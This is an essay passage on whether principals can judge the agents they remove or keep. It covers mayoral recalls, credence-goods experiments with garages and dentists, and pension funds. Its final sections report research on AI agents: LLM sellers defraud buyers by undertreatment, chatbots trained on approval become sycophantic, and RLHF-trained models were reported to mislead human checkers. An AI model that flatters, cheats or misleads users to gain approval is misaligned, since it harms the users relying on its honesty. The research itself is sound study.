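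Municipalities that had removed a mayor also spent about a third less in the following term. Artiles and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was slightly weaker new mayors, a weaker opposition, or something else.

A weaker pool of replacements matters most when the gap between the removal rates for good and bad officials is small. Suppose half of 100 mayors are good, and voters remove 30 percent of the good ones and 36 percent of the bad ones. That removes 15 good mayors and 18 bad ones, so about 45 percent of those removed were good. If a smaller share of their replacements are good, the towns would have done better to keep everyone. With the gap of 0.4 in the earlier example, only a quarter of those removed were good, so the pool could get much worse before removal did any harm.

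Artiles and colleagues suggest that organisers should have to present plausible evidence of poor performance before a vote. This would stop some vendettas, but it would give power to whoever judges the evidence. An interview by Güngör about research on recalls in Ecuador says that unelected authorities there can decide whether the reasons for a recall are sufficient, which invites manipulation by the people the recall is meant to control.

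### When village leaders learn how to remove a mayor

Perhaps the gap is small because people don't know how to find out what a mayor has done or how to start a recall. Renard Sexton tested this in the Piura region of northern Peru by randomly assigning half of 80 villages to receive a half-day workshop (*The Perverse Effects of Civic Education*, 2017). The workshop included a video explaining where local revenue comes from, how residents can take part in planning the budget and how to recall a mayor, followed by a discussion. The organisers took care not to encourage a recall.

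*The Unintended Effects of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Sexton, 2022) reports that after the workshops, village leaders became less satisfied with their mayors and more willing to support protests and recalls. But the workshops did not change how many recalls people started, and local governments performed no better in the following year. Leaders instead withdrew from budget meetings, which each could do alone, whereas a recall would have required organising thousands of others.

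The 2017 draft reports that support for a recall rose sharply where the mayor had spent little of the budget, but not where the mayor had done reasonably well. People also became more likely to start recalls against poor performers, who responded by spending even less. J-PAL's *Accountability and Transparency in the Mining Sector of Peru*, a summary by a research network that supports randomised trials, repeats the findings on recalls and spending.

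These results are weak evidence that informed people can tell which mayors to remove. The randomised comparison of recalls included only 23 districts, and the difference between good and poor performers was clear only after Sexton added districts from outside the random assignment. The published finding of no overall change is safer. It suggests that people can have a low opinion of an official and know how to remove one, but still find that too few others will join them.

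### Taiwan's mass recalls

In Taiwan, the parties had no trouble organising people. President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) lost its majority in the legislature in January 2024. The Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, then worked with a smaller party to expand the legislature's powers and cut the government's budget. Civic groups responded by campaigning to recall KMT legislators across the island, with the DPP's support.

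Taiwanese law protects legislators from recall during their first year. As in Peru, organisers acted quickly, filing many petitions within days of that year ending. They needed signatures from 1 percent of a district's voters to begin and 10 percent to force a vote. A recall then succeeded if votes in favour outnumbered votes against and amounted to at least a quarter of the electorate. Twenty-four KMT legislators faced recall votes in July 2025 and seven more did in August. All 31 kept their seats. KMT supporters tried to recall DPP legislators in return, but none of their petitions led to a vote.

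A campaign against nearly every KMT district legislator can't have picked its targets for being lazy or incompetent. The DPP held 51 of 113 seats, so it needed to gain six through recalls and by-elections to win back control. Supporters of the campaign could reply that they were judging performance, because the legislators had loyally followed their party in voting for laws that the campaign considered dangerous. But that reason applied equally to legislators who worked hard for their districts and those who did nothing.

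The results suggest that a partisan recall is harder to win when the target's party has a solid base. A Peruvian mayor who won with 35 percent of the vote faces an electorate that mostly preferred other candidates, while many KMT legislators could rely on roughly the same majority that elected them. Since every legislator survived, the results don't show how well voters judge individuals.

### Sharks and football

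If voters respond to outcomes, they might respond to ones that officials had no influence over. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels call this blind retrospection. Their best-known example, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916 and emptied the beach resorts. Achen and Bartels compared President Woodrow Wilson's results in that November's election with his results in 1912, and estimated that the attacks lowered his vote share in the beach counties by about three percentage points. They argued that voters had punished him for something no president could have prevented.

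Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reassessed this claim in 2018. They compared every recorded fatal shark attack in American history with county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect became smaller and less certain when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. The same kind of comparison also often produced similar "effects" by chance in states and years without any attacks.

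Achen and Bartels replied that their choices reflected what they knew about New Jersey politics at the time, and that their argument never rested on shark attacks alone. They had also estimated that Al Gore lost 2.8 million votes in the 2000 presidential election because of droughts and floods. The shark example now looks weak. The larger collection of attacks doesn't support it, and one state in one election isn't strong evidence about voters in general.

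The dispute over football began in 2010, when Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo compared college football results with elections between 1964 and 2008. When the local team won in the ten days before an election, the incumbent party's vote share in the team's home county was about 1.6 percentage points higher. Games played after the election had no such effect, as one would expect if the wins were changing votes.

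Fowler and Pablo Montagnes argued in 2015 that the apparent effect of college football wins on votes for incumbents was probably a fluke, even though the original researchers had followed good practice. If winning cheers people up and makes them kinder to incumbents, the effect should be strongest where people care most about football, but Fowler and Montagnes found it was stronger where people cared less. It was also just as strong when the incumbent wasn't running, and professional football, which is more popular, had no effect. Malhotra, Mo and two colleagues later repeated the analysis using newer elections and a plan fixed in advance, but the two sides still disagreed in 2023. The effect may exist, but the failed predictions are a good reason not to base a theory of voters on it.

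The evidence that voters punish officials for bad weather is stronger, though doing so is less clearly a mistake. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that American voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded much more strongly to whether a governor asked for federal help and whether the president granted it. Voters were therefore paying attention to something officials could control.

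Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argued in 2018 that it can be sensible to punish officials after a disaster that nobody could have prevented. Suppose voters in a town re-elect every mayor in dry years because they have no complaints. In a flood year, they learn whether the mayor maintained the flood barrier, and they remove any mayor who didn't. Mayors then do worse on average after floods, even though they don't cause the rain and the voters have made no mistake. An average loss of votes after a flood therefore doesn't show that voters punished mayors without considering their performance.

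Voters can also make a real mistake and still separate good officials from bad ones. Suppose a good governor would win 54 percent of the vote and a bad one 47 percent, and a football victory adds 1.6 points for either. The good governor still wins and the bad one loses. The victory would save a bad governor only in a close race. The shark and football findings show at most that voters respond to irrelevant events, while the size of the signal gap depends on how much they also respond to officials' performance.

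### How large is the gap?

The gap for visible local services is probably small but above zero. In Peru, the effect of waste collection on re-election was about six percentage points, similar to the effect of publishing an average audit in Brazil. Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found in 2017 that incumbents in San Diego did worse in neighbourhoods where residents had complained more about potholes.

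A gap of 0.06 would do little to help voters select better mayors, but it could still give a mayor who badly wants to keep the job a reason to arrange daily collection. Mayors also provide many services, and if voters respond a little to each, the gap between a mayor who does everything well and one who does everything badly could be considerably larger.

On complex policy, voters are often about as likely to remove a good official as a poor one. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparation. They also estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Residents can see relief money arrive after a flood, but they can't see the flood that a barrier prevented. Voters may even favor the worse official, such as a mayor who spends the flood barrier's maintenance money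 on roads.

Education seems to fall in between. Christopher Berry and William Howell found in 2007 that voters in South Carolina punished school board members for poor test scores in 2000 but not in 2002 or 2004. They suggest this was partly because newspapers paid less attention to the scores in the later elections. Voters may therefore remove officials over school results only when someone makes those results easy to see, so Guerrero's argument fits the evidence best where results stay hidden.

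Most of these studies use whatever figures a government happened to collect. A better study would send inspectors to a random sample of towns early in each mayor's term to measure both visible services, such as waste collection, and less visible ones, such as the condition of drains. Researchers would then record who organised a recall or challenged the mayor, how people voted and how well the successor did on the same measures. They would need a lot of towns. Suppose half the mayors are good and a quarter of all mayors lose. With 376 votes, as in Haman's analysis, the smallest difference between how often good and bad mayors lose that researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is about 12.5 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, they would need about 2,350 votes.

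Ordinary elections in a country such as Brazil, which has more than 5,500 municipalities, could supply that many. The inspectors could publish their results before the vote in a random half of the towns and after it in the rest, though they would report urgent dangers to residents immediately. A gap in the towns where results came out after the vote would show how much people can judge from what they see for themselves. If the gap was larger in the other towns, the difference would show how much the inspectors had added.

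## Does the freedom to switch keep experts honest?

A voter needs thousands of other people to agree before she can remove a mayor, but a customer can leave a garage on her own after one bad repair. She can also remember which garage disappointed her and compare prices before choosing another. If the right to replace an agent helps people who can't judge the work, it should help her. But Guerrero's argument, if it also holds for clients, implies that garages will keep cheating wherever she can't detect it.

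This is hard to test with real garages, because researchers often can't tell what a car needed either. Dulleck and colleagues instead set up a laboratory market in which they controlled what each buyer needed. Their 936 participants, all students, traded for real money over 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers.

### One seller's choice

Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller can find out which. A car that won't start, for example, might have a loose cable or a dead starter motor. The minor treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only minor problems, while the major treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. Treatment is worth 10 to the buyer if it solves the problem and nothing otherwise. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and anyone who doesn't trade in a round receives 1.6.

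In the basic version of the market, sellers most often asked 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. If no rules restrain the seller, these are the main possibilities at those prices:

| Buyer's problem | What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Gives major treatment, charges 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Major | Gives minor treatment, charges 8 (undertreatment) | 6 | −8 |
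| Minor | Gives minor treatment, charges 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Minor | Gives minor treatment, charges 8 (overcharging) | 6 | 2 |
| Minor | Gives major treatment, charges 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 |

A seller who cares only about money gives every buyer the minor treatment and charges 8. Buyers who lose 8 know that the seller left their problem unsolved. Buyers who gain 2 can't tell whether they paid a fair price for major treatment or were defrauded in one of the other two ways. All the buyers could therefore tell whether they had been undertreated, which many patients can't.

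In an average round, 45 percent of buyers traded, even though this market should collapse in theory. Some 27 percent of sellers gave the right treatment every time, although they gained nothing by it. The theory predicts collapse because buyers who expect only minor treatment have an even chance of having their problem solved, which is worth 5 on average, so they would pay at most 3. At that price the seller earns 1 and would rather stay out.

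### What switching changed

In the baseline market, buyers met a random, anonymous seller each round. In other versions, they could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, choose among all four after seeing their prices, or both. Dulleck and colleagues combined these freedoms with two safeguards. Under verifiability, sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave. Under liability, they had to solve the buyer's problem. Efficiency in the table is the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

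| Safeguard | Market | Buyers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Efficiency | Average price paid | Buyer's income per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 45% | 53% | 0.18 | 7.08 | 1.00 |
| None | Identifiable, competing sellers | 85% | 64% | 0.14 | 5.80 | 0.94 |
| Verifiability | Baseline | 50% | 60% | 0.16 | 6.44 | 1.06 |
| Verifiability | Identifiable, competing sellers | 93% | 36% | 0.46 | 5.58 | 2.59 |
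| Liability | Baseline | 82% | None possible | 0.84 | 7.77 | 2.12 |
| Liability | Identifiable, competing sellers | 98% | None possible | 0.96 | 5.24 | 4.71 |

With no safeguards, the freedom to switch nearly doubled trade, which was a statistically significant rise. Undertreatment and efficiency did not change significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that this freedom made sellers behave worse. But buyers still earned less than the 1.6 they could have had by not trading. More trade did little good because bad trades create about as much value as not trading. An honest sale creates 6 on average, the buyer's 10 minus an average cost of 4. A sale by someone who always gives minor treatment creates 3 on average, slightly less than the 3.2 that a buyer and a seller in the baseline market would get between them by not trading.

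Sellers did respond in other ways. Prices fell, and overcharging dropped from 88 to 62 percent, both significant changes. Buyers never learned which treatment they had received, but they could see which of the two prices they had paid.

It is harder to explain why undertreatment persisted, because buyers could see that too. An honest seller always solved the problem, while one who gave only minor treatment solved it half the time. That signal gap of 0.5 is far larger than the gap of about 0.06 for waste collection in Peru. Buyers also reacted to undertreatment. In the baseline markets without liability, 57 percent bought again in the round after a seller solved their problem, compared with 32 percent after a seller undertreated them.

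Low prices probably explain part of it. Undertreating one major problem saves the seller 4. A seller who charges every buyer the same price and treats them honestly earns that price minus 4 per visit, on average. At a price of 8, cheating therefore loses the seller money if it drives the buyer away for more than one visit. At 6, the buyer has to stay away for more than two visits, and at 5 for more than four. Competition pushed prices down towards the level where a loyal customer was hardly worth keeping. Buyers added to this pressure by looking for bargains. When they could recognise and choose sellers but had no other protection, 64 percent picked a seller with the lowest price for major treatment.

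Another laboratory study supports this explanation. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed, and concluded that falling prices hinder competition on quality.

Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation had less effect in their markets than in similar earlier ones because cheating sometimes went undetected, as it did whenever the buyer had only a minor problem. In the earlier markets, run by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, poor quality always showed, and reputation and competition had large effects.

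### Matching the bill to the work

Verifiability alone had no measurable effect. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had earlier suggested asking the garage for the replaced parts, but with this kind of check in the baseline market, undertreatment was still 60 percent. When buyers could also recognise sellers and choose among them, undertreatment fell to 36 percent and efficiency nearly tripled. Both changes were significant.

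The prices may explain why the combination worked. A seller who undertreats always saves 4 in costs. Without verifiability, the seller can still charge the higher price and keep all 4, but with it, the seller has to charge the lower price and loses the difference. In the baseline market with verifiability, that difference averaged about 1.9 where trade took place, so cheating still gained 2.1. Among identifiable, competing sellers, the difference was 3.0, so cheating gained only 1.0. The threat of a customer leaving can outweigh a gain of 1 much more easily than a gain of 4.

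Recognising sellers may have mattered more than choosing among them. Undertreatment was 38 percent when buyers could only recognise sellers and 53 percent when they could only choose. Neither figure differed significantly from 60 percent, but each of these versions had just six groups, so the comparisons could easily have missed a real effect.

The improvement came with more overtreatment, which buyers still couldn't detect. It rose from 5 to 19 percent of minor problems, also a significant change.

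Liability made a much bigger difference. It raised efficiency to 0.84 in the baseline market, where buyers could neither recognise nor choose sellers. Sellers still overcharged three-quarters of the buyers with minor problems, and average prices were higher than without liability. But because sellers now had to solve the problem, buyers who were free to switch could safely shop for the lowest price. Adding that freedom cut the average price from 7.77 to 5.24 and more than doubled buyers' income.

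### AI agents in the same market

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran nearly the same market with agents powered by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. Buyers could always choose among four sellers, so the repeated games tested the effect of also being able to recognise them. Without safeguards, the direction of this effect depended on the sellers' instructions.

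| Sellers' instructions | Could buyers recognise sellers? | Income of four buyers over 16 rounds | Major problems undertreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | No | 160 | 100% |
| Maximise your own payoff | Yes | 55 | 100% |
| No stated objective | No | 103 | 99.8% |
| No stated objective | Yes | 184 | 87% |

Four buyers who never traded would have earned 102. Erlei and Meub report that both income differences are highly significant, but the incomes are a poor guide to how sellers behaved. The self-interested sellers undertreated every major problem in both versions, and buyers paid similar prices (3.9 and 4.1). The remaining difference must come from how often buyers happened to have minor problems. The reported figures imply that 69 percent of purchases were for minor problems when buyers couldn't recognise sellers, but only 48 percent when they could.

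If exactly half the problems had been minor, with the same prices and conduct, recognition would still have lowered the earnings of buyers facing self-interested sellers, from about 79 to 67, and raised those of buyers facing the default sellers, from about 41 to 71. Both effects would have been much smaller than they were, and all four groups of buyers would have done better by not trading. The clearest benefit of recognition is that undertreatment among the default sellers fell from nearly 100 to 87 percent.

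Verifiability didn't help these buyers the way it had helped the students. The self-interested and default sellers still undertreated at least 97 percent of major problems, whether or not buyers could recognise them. According to Erlei and Meub, the AI buyers looked mainly for low prices and ignored what the two prices revealed about a seller's incentives.

Changing the sellers' instructions had a far greater effect than giving buyers more freedom. With no safeguards, sellers instructed to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller undertreated only 3 to 6 percent of major problems. They also charged so little that they lost money, so a company would be unlikely to deploy them with those instructions.

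Buyers might use their freedom better if they knew what each seller was trying to achieve. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this in a single round of trading with human buyers. Human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and choose its objective. When buyers couldn't see the objectives and had no other safeguards, 53 percent chose a self-interested AI, which charged less than the other AI sellers. When buyers could see the objectives, only 11 percent did, and most moved to an AI that aimed for the highest combined payoff. Total income rose from 52 to 74 percent of the highest possible amount.

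These buyers chose well without being able to judge a treatment, much as Mansbridge's voters might look for a representative who already shares their aims. But the buyers could rely on the stated objectives because Erlei controlled the experiment. The sellers also didn't know that buyers might see which objectives they chose, so they had no reason to choose one just to attract buyers. In a real market, someone would have to check that the AI was following the objective its owner advertised.

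Liability also raised income in a related experiment, in which Erlei compared human sellers with AI sellers instructed to maximise their own earnings. Without safeguards, markets with human sellers achieved 61 percent of the possible income and those with AI sellers about 38 percent. Under liability, both achieved about 84 percent.

### Real garages and second opinions

Real garages might care more about keeping customers than students who play sellers for an hour, because the students have no business to lose. Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) describes how the economist Henry Schneider took a used Subaru to 40 garages after loosening the battery cable and draining some of the coolant. He told each garage that the car sometimes didn't start and asked for a thorough inspection. Only 27 told him about the cable, and 11 mentioned the coolant.

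Schneider also varied whether the customer seemed likely to come back. Garages undertreated and overtreated many customers, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve their work. With so few garages, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Some of the failures may have been due to incompetence, and a garage can't quickly become competent because it hopes for future business.

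Other evidence from car owners is more favourable to switching. Rasch and Waibel used undercover tests by Germany's automobile association and found that garages facing more competition had less incentive to overcharge, while garages that cared little about their reputation had more. Competitive areas may differ from others in ways that also affect honesty, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be.

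*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines emissions inspections in California, where an inspector might fail a car to sell repairs. Drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and firms that failed many cars lost business. This gives inspectors a strong reason not to invent faults. But a driver whose car pollutes also wants it to pass, so the same pressure can make inspectors too lenient. The threat of leaving works here because drivers can see whether they got the pass they wanted, though an accurate inspection may have failed the car.

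A customer can also get a second opinion from a rival before deciding whether to leave. Suppose half of all cars need major repairs, and 30 percent of garages recommend them for every car, while the rest recommend them only when needed. Of the customers who are told they need major repairs, 23 percent don't need them. If a second garage, chosen at random, also recommends major repairs, the chance that they are unnecessary falls to 8 percent. If major repairs cost 4 more than minor ones, a second opinion saves an average of 0.65, so it is worth getting if it costs less.

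In a 2016 laboratory experiment, Mimra, Alexander Rasch and Christian Waibel found that sellers overtreated less often when buyers could get a second opinion. This is good evidence that consulting rivals can reduce fraud that buyers can't detect even afterwards. But the benefit depends on whether the garage recommending the cheaper repair is telling the truth. If it isn't liable for the result, it could win the customer by calling a major problem minor, and the second opinion would replace overtreatment with undertreatment.

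Having many rivals nearby may not be enough to keep experts honest. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. More than a quarter recommended treatment, and the number of other practices nearby made no significant difference to whether they did. Dentists with shorter waiting times, who presumably had more free appointments to fill, were more likely to recommend treatment.

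### When pension funds fire their managers

Unlike most patients and car owners, pension funds employ specialists, hire consultants and can see exactly what return an investment manager earned. After firing a manager, they can also see roughly how they would have done by staying, because the manager usually goes on investing for other clients.

In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008), Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal studied 3,400 organisations that ran pension plans and similar funds between 1994 and 2003. These organisations tended to hire managers who had recently beaten the market, but the managers didn't go on beating it. Goyal and Wahal found that organisations that replaced a manager would have earned about the same if they had kept the old one.

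Clients who can see a manager's returns may still learn little about the manager's skill. Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by 1 percentage point a year on average, an unskilled one only matches it, and luck typically moves each year's result by 5 points. After three years, the skilled manager is ahead of the market 64 percent of the time and the unskilled one 50 percent of the time. If half of all managers are skilled, replacing everyone who fell behind raises the share of skilled managers only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. Clients gain an average of 0.03 percentage points a year, which could easily be less than the cost of moving their money.

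Funds may also choose replacements for the wrong reasons. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2024) compared the manager hired in each of 5,245 later decisions with others who offered the same kind of investment at the time. Over the next three years, the hired managers' total returns were 0.93 percentage points lower. Public pension funds accounted for the whole shortfall, while other investors' choices did about as well as the alternatives.

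Personal connections between a fund and a manager made the fund about 18 percent more likely to hire the manager but didn't lead to better returns. A fund that fires a manager for poor results may therefore choose the next one partly because someone on its staff knows them.

In both studies, firing a manager didn't, on average, get these funds a better one, even though they could see the results. The power to fire may still be useful, because the threat may keep all managers working harder. If it does, a fired manager and a replacement could perform equally well because both fear dismissal.

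### What liability asks someone to verify

When a customer leaves a garage, the garage loses the profit it would have made from her future visits. The threat of leaving is weak if the garage earns little on each visit or never expected to see her again. Liability makes the garage pay when a repair fails, so it can protect a tourist whose car breaks down once, or a customer who doesn't know which other garage would be better.

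In the laboratory, liability was perfect because sellers could not leave a problem unsolved. Elsewhere, somebody has to enforce liability. Suppose a garage saves 4 by undertreating and owes the customer 10 if she can prove that the repair failed. The garage then has reason to do the job properly only if it thinks she has a more than 40 percent chance of proving it. A patient with back pain might have only a 10 percent chance of proving her case, so damages would have to exceed 40 to outweigh the same saving.

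A court needs to establish that the problem remains and that the seller is responsible for it. This is often easier than evaluating the work. If a car still won't start after a repair, a judge can order a refund without knowing what was wrong with it. But as Dulleck and colleagues point out, a court may be unable to confirm that a patient is still in pain, and a treatment can also fail because the patient ignored the doctor's instructions. If the court can't rule that out, careful doctors will have to pay too, and will probably raise their fees.

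Liability can also encourage overtreatment when the expert is unsure what the problem is. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a patient needs the major treatment, which costs 4 more than the minor one. If the doctor would owe 20 when the minor treatment fails, choosing it carries an expected liability of 5, so the doctor chooses the major one. But the extra treatment is worth only 2.5 to the patient on average, less than the 4 it costs, because there is only a 25 percent chance that the patient needs it and solving the problem is worth 10.

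Making a seller liable for overtreatment as well would require showing that the customer never needed the work. If a garage replaced a car's engine, for example, a mechanic would have to examine the old one, which the garage may already have scrapped.

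## Can an agent shape the signals by which it is judged?

A garage that scraps an old engine also destroys the evidence that the engine was sound. Agents can also influence what a principal sees in subtler ways. A doctor with a warm manner may keep patients whom a better but blunter doctor would lose, and a mayor can repave the main road just before an election. The signal gap discussed so far depends on how good the work is and how much of it the principal can see. It may also shrink over time, because if principals keep the agents who please them, those who remain will include the agents best at pleasing.

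Most of the evidence on this comes from AI agents. Companies train them partly on people's approval, and a user can switch to a rival in minutes. Researchers can also give an agent the same task hundreds of times and inspect what it did, which they can't do with a surgeon.

### How selection changes the gap

In one common way of training a chatbot, people first judge its answers. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?*, the company trains a second model to predict those judgments, then rewards the chatbot for answers that the second model scores highly. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, which includes correct answers but can also include compliments and a confident tone, even if nobody at the company wants them.

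In the earlier example, a good agent looked satisfactory 80 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent, a gap of 0.4. Suppose flattery wins over a fraction f of the people who would otherwise be dissatisfied. If all agents flatter, the gap becomes:

(1 − f)(a − b)

If only the bad agents flatter, it becomes:

a − b − f(1 − b)

| Dissatisfied people won over by flattery (f) | Gap if all agents flatter | Gap if only bad agents flatter |
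|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 67% | 0.13 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.04 | −0.14 |

When all agents flatter equally, the approval gap between good and bad agents shrinks but never turns negative. It can turn negative only if the worse agents flatter more, and they have a stronger reason to because they have more dissatisfied people to win over. With f at 50 percent, flattery raises a bad agent's approval by 30 points and a good agent's by only 10. A smaller gap also weakens the threat of removal. With a gap of 0.04, effort is worthwhile only if the agent values the position more than 25 times as much as avoiding the effort, compared with 2.5 times for a gap of 0.4.

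Choosing agents by approval can still improve the service. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a chatbot that vary three times as much in charm as in quality. If charm and quality are unrelated, the most popular version will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 2.5 if the company chose directly by quality. In this example, choosing by approval makes the service worse only if more charming versions tend to be lower in quality, with a correlation below −1/3. The effect of choosing by approval therefore depends heavily on how often pleasing users conflicts with serving them.

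### Can users tell how much an AI helps them?

METR, the evaluator that now has staff inside Anthropic, tested this with skilled users. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they regularly worked on. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward the developers still thought it had saved them about 20 percent.

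The developers in the trial were about as well placed to judge an AI as any user could be. They knew the projects, could read the code, and only had to judge how long the work took. But nobody did the same task twice, so even these experts lacked the comparison they needed to evaluate the AI. A developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI couldn't observe that it would have taken 100 minutes without it. However, the trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that the developers would have chosen the wrong AI system from several.

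The tools have since improved. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less, though both estimates were compatible with a modest slowdown. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20.

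Developers who say that AI speeds them up are probably right by now, but developers said the same in early 2025, when it was slowing them down. If users give the same verdict whether or not an AI helps, their verdict is weak evidence of whether it helps, even when it is correct.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, people can learn to discount their impressions after seeing how wrong such impressions can be.

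Counting output avoids relying on impressions, but it doesn't measure quality. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that AI had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before.

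A developer may be right that she writes code faster with AI and still overrate it, because a colleague has to find the bugs. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from the software analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers' gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

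### Do users prefer flattery?

AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

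Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of an AI. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not. People who talked to the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If participants wanted an honest outside view, their ratings favoured the version that was worse at giving one.

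In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs: one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

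In another of these experiments, people rated the flattering AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but about the same for information and practical advice. When asked about each separately, they did not mistake comfort for better advice. A single thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two the user liked, so a company that trains on it may make its AI more comforting and believe that the advice has improved.

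Users may also miss effects that build up slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people talk to one of the three AIs every other day for three weeks, or to none. Those with the flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users are unlikely to attribute such a small change to the chatbot.

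The best evidence against a race towards flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people did tasks such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, and said which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The ordinary chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they used the chatbot than if they had no AI, and chatbot users did better on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it.

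Conlon and Schwardmann instructed one version to flatter much more. Participants who used it found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. A comparison with 102 other models from 17 companies showed no trend towards more flattery over time.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared roughly the usual amount of flattery with much less. Users may like about as much flattery as they now get, in which case competition would keep it near its present level. The type of question probably matters too, since people have less of their self-image at stake in a share-price forecast than in a quarrel with a sister.

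Some of what looks like a taste for flattery is a reasonable preference for models that agree when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between AI answers. People preferred the more validating answer slightly more often, but ties were common, and the strongest preferences for validation often came in cases where the user deserved it.

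### Ratings of conversations that could harm users

To see what people do outside experiments, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using an automated tool rather than reading them individually. They looked for conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

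In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. The tool found these cases partly by looking for regret, so low ratings are to be expected. They still suggest that users judge a conversation differently once they see a bad outcome, but someone who regrets a message a week later probably won't go back and change the rating.

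This sample includes only people who chose to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard model of the kind companies use to predict people's judgments. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of risky answers. This suggests that this sort of training does little to worsen or reduce the problem.

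### What happened when companies trained on approval

In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on predicted human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. Training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about stories and 18 on programming problems.

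The finding has not held up well. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training setup cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained the answer. The model that awarded the scores couldn't see the story either. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and earned nothing for accuracy, so it could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively. When the critics restored the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller corrections, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They repeated only one of the experiments, and not the part with human judges, but their result makes sense. Training on approval can make answers more accurate if whoever approves them can see the relevant evidence.

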